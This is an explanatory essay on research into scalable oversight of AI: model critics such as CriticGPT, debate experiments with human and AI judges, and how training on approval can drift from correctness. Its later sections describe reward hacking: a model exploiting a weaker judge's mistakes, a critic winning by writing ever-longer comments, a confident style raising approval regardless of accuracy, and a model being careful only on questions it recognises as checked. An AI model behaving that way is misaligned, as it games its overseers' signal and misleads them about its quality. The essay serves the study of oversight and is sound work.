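In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles, with or without critiques written by a model. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story is set in a video game, which is clear from its king's name, "Minecraft Steve". People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. When other people had written summaries to mislead, those with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

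Most of the flaws that people reported with help came straight from the critic. They used about as many of its comments as the number of flaws people found without help, which implies that they added only about half that number themselves. The critic may have listed the obvious flaws first, or people may have searched less once they had a list. Saunders and colleagues counted flaws, so the results don't show how often people rejected a good summary.

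They also found that a model can sometimes tell that an answer is flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat the lack of a criticism from the model as proof that an answer is right.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic for computer code, called CriticGPT, in these steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They had a critic at hand and tried to choose bugs that it sometimes missed.
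2. The contractors rated several critiques of the altered code, including whether each one caught the inserted bug and whether it invented others.
3. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings.
4. They trained the critic to write critiques that the second model rated highly.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language reviewed code themselves. They spent about 50 minutes on each piece and could run it, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. On ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's comments to a person's 63% of the time.

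Contractors who worked with the critic started from its comments, which they could keep, delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added any. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, so the people helped mainly by filtering out false criticism. However, the people who rated the critiques could see a description of the real bug. Ordinary reviewers will find it harder to tell a real bug from an invented one because they have no such description.

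More recently, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI critics without human reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Critics tend to miss omissions, which leave no false sentence to quote and comment on. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when several critics' comments are combined.

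### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. A typical debate goes as follows:

1. The organisers take a question with two possible answers and assign one to each debater, usually two copies of the same model.
2. Both debaters argue for their answers.
3. Each reads the other's argument and replies, often for several rounds.
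4. The judge picks an answer. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets a reward and the loser doesn't.

According to the replies, debate differs from the pairs of opposing arguments that Si and colleagues and Jain and colleagues showed to people, because each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, and that the debater with the true answer therefore usually has the advantage.

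The judge has to recognise a successful refutation but doesn't have to know the answer. If two debaters disagree about a baseball manager's rank, as the two texts in the experiment by Si and colleagues did, one of them can quote the official list. This settles the disagreement if the judge can open the list or if the software confirms that the quotation is genuine. Otherwise the other debater can make up a list, and the judge again has to compare how convincing the two sound.

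### Why the early results differ

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns, in which people debated reading comprehension questions about long texts and other people judged. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these debates did not make judges significantly more accurate.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. They compared debate with what they called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate worked better than consultancy in this setting. Kenton and colleagues add that it worked with skilled human debaters but not with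 GPT-4.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judges, and they used language models as debaters. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes how judges with a single adviser became less accurate when the adviser was stronger, because they agreed with it more often and half of the advice was wrong.

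Several differences could explain why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit. In a single-turn debate, nobody can answer a false claim, and a second turn allows only one reply. When the text is hidden from the judge, the judge also has more to learn from a debate, and the honest debater has a source to quote from. The early experiments differed in more than one of these ways, so their results don't show which mattered most. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues suggests that hiding the text matters. With weaker language models as judges and nothing hidden from them, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

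### Debates with human judges in 2025 and 2026

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. After giving a first answer, they questioned either two debaters or a single adviser over three rounds. All the debaters and advisers were GPT-4o with access to sources, which they cited. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

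The published table breaks down the single adviser's effect, giving the share of sessions in which people agreed with a position before and after they heard the AI. In a debate only one side is right, so the agreement rates can be calculated from accuracy.

| | Before adviser | After adviser | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position accepted | 62% | 84% | 63% | 70% |
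| Wrong position accepted | 39% | 63% | 37% | 30% |
| Discrimination *d′* | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Acceptance tendency *c* | 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The single adviser raised people's acceptance of right and wrong positions by almost the same amount, as explanations did in many of the earlier experiments. Debate made people better at telling right positions from wrong ones.

However, debate's ten-point lead in final accuracy depends on how often the adviser is wrong, and real models are right more than half of the time. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people would be more accurate with a single adviser than with a debate whenever the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that is right on 900 of 1,000 claims, people would catch about 70 of the 100 errors after a debate and 37 after hearing a single adviser. But they would also reject about 270 correct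 answers after a debate, compared with 145 after hearing a single adviser. The estimate is rough, because the claims a real model gets wrong are probably harder for people too.

Carro and colleagues tested debates on subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 served as the debaters, and each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person judged only one debate or adviser.

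Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from a single adviser. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group. With 92 judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the judges may have done no better than guessing. The debate group also started unusually low. If the debate had only made everyone guess again at random, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which would account for over half of the reported gain. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

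Combining several judges' answers and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other before answering did not improve accuracy further.

An honest debater can also lose to one who uses rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. In most debates, one side used a trick: more text, specialist jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick moved at least one AI judge, so tricks chosen at random might have a smaller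 effect.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But that side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the second pair may just have been harder.

Among judges who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This could mean that judges do better when they look for something they can check, although stories with clearer physical evidence may be easier to solve.

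Recchia and colleagues compared debate with simply copying a good model's answers, which none of the experiments above did, though their design was simpler than a full debate. They gave 192 Prolific workers four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right for exactly three of the four, and the workers knew it was usually but not always right. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

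People who saw both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the model's 75%. On the questions the model got wrong, people who had seen both arguments did better, but the researchers had not planned this analysis.

Across both groups, people were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had answered wrongly. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to the right answer when people questioned it. In 40 others, people noticed that the model had contradicted itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. A more consistent model might not have given them these clues.

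A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave people far better conditions. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 or more per question to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 answers from GPT-4. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. For every wrong answer, experts had confirmed that at least one point on the list was likely to lead towards the truth. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%, while copying GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Reviewers may still fail to recognise a flaw when a list points them towards it.

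Debate may also help less as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who compared ways for a weaker AI to oversee a stronger one in four kinds of game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as that gap widened.

### When approval becomes the reward

To train a language model on human feedback, developers usually have people compare answers, train a second model to predict their preferences and then reward the first model for answers that score well. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the model gets a reward of 1 if a reviewer approves its answer and 0 otherwise. If it answers correctly with probability *q*, its average reward is

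*q* · *a1* + (1 − *q*) · *a0* = *a0* + *q* · (*a1* − *a0*)

where *a1* and *a0* are again the shares of correct and wrong answers that the reviewer approves. The reward for being correct is therefore *a1* − *a0*. In the invented example, explanations cut it from 0.30 to 0.20, even though they made the reviewer more accurate.

A model can also gain reward by getting people to approve more of its answers, whether or not they are correct. If a more confident style raises the approval rates for correct answers (*a1*) and incorrect answers (*a0*) by ten percentage points each, the average reward rises by 0.1. To gain as much without changing its style, the model would have to raise its accuracy by 0.1 / (*a1* − *a0*).

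| What the reviewer has | Average reward at 80% accuracy | *a1* − *a0* | Accuracy gain worth as much as the new style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.74 | 0.30 | 33 points |
| Explanations | 0.86 | 0.20 | 50 points |
| A critic, and believes every comment | 0.61 | 0.45 | 22 points |

A model that is already right 80% of the time can't improve by 50 points, so when reviewers see explanations, the new style raises its reward more than any possible gain in accuracy would. Showing reviewers explanations alone also raises the average reward from 0.74 to 0.86, which a developer could mistake for progress. The reviewer who believes every comment from the critic is less accurate than the one without help (71% against 74%), but gives the model a stronger incentive to be correct.

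The reward can even be higher for wrong answers. On the deliberately tricky questions that Kim and colleagues used, people without help accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, *a1* − *a0*, was about −0.11 without help and about +0.05 with links to sources. Training a model on the approval of people without help would have taught it to repeat popular misconceptions.

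Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human approval can raise approval without making answers more correct. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since followed the process over the course of training, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the person. They used mathematics problems with known answers, which they withheld from the judge. A weaker Gemini model judged the solutions of a stronger one, which was rewarded when the judge rated its answer correct.

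The stronger model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell, and the judge got worse at telling the model's correct solutions from its wrong ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the model learns to exploit mistakes in the reward instead of getting better at the task.

The researchers then added a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and was rewarded when the judge agreed. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy no longer declined. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the known answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

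In early trials the critic learned to write longer and longer comments, and it won almost every time because length impressed the judge. The researchers had to limit its comments to 150 words, which they admit can stop it from explaining a subtle flaw. They think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it in some such way.

It's unclear how well this carries over to human judges. People may resist long comments better than a small model does, or they may get tired and skip them. Carro and colleagues also tried debates with AI judges. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance.

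### Repairing the signal

Developers don't have to train models on reviewers' raw approval. They can improve the reviewing procedure, mix in questions with known answers, or reward the model for results instead of reviewers' opinions. Each of these can help to a limited extent.

In the tests by Jain and colleagues, what raters saw affected *a1* − *a0*. On the doubtful sentences, it was about 0.33 without help, 0.43 with evidence and 0.31 with evidence plus the AI's reasoning and verdict. Training a model on the approval of raters who saw only evidence would therefore have rewarded accuracy most, at least until raters had practised. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges rate the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide, as some courts and debating contests do, though nobody has tested this on AI debates. Money alone may not be enough, since a possible bonus of £6 had no measurable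 effect in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

Known answers are more powerful. If a developer already knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and gives the reward accordingly, the reward for being correct becomes

(1 − *s*) · (*a1* − *a0*) + *s*

In the example with explanations, checking a tenth of the answers this way raises it from 0.20 to 0.28, almost as high as without explanations. The inserted bugs in McAleese and colleagues' study served a similar purpose. The contractors knew where the bug was, so they could tell whether a critique had found it. When they rated critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with each other less, and the resulting critics were worse.

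Planted errors can also be used to measure *a0* directly. If reviewers approve 70 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 61% and 79%, provided that planted errors resemble real ones. They may not, since McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were harder to spot and more serious than those people had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary work. A model could also learn to recognise the kind of question that has a known answer and be careful only on those questions.

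Rewards based on results don't need a reviewer, because a program can compare a final number with the solution or run code against a set of tests. But Liu and colleagues point out that code can pass an incomplete test without doing what the user wanted, and that a correct final number is weak evidence of sound reasoning. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was also larger for a model trained on known answers than for one trained with an AI judge.

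The tasks that most need oversight, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents, usually have no answer to check against. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for such cases, which is to have AI help with oversight. The plan also includes monitoring and limits on what a model can access, in case training on that oversight produces a model that works against its developers. Kenton and colleagues mention a more immediate difficulty, which is that a developer without the answers wouldn't know when to stop training. In their experiments without the critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, and they could see the peak because they had the answers.
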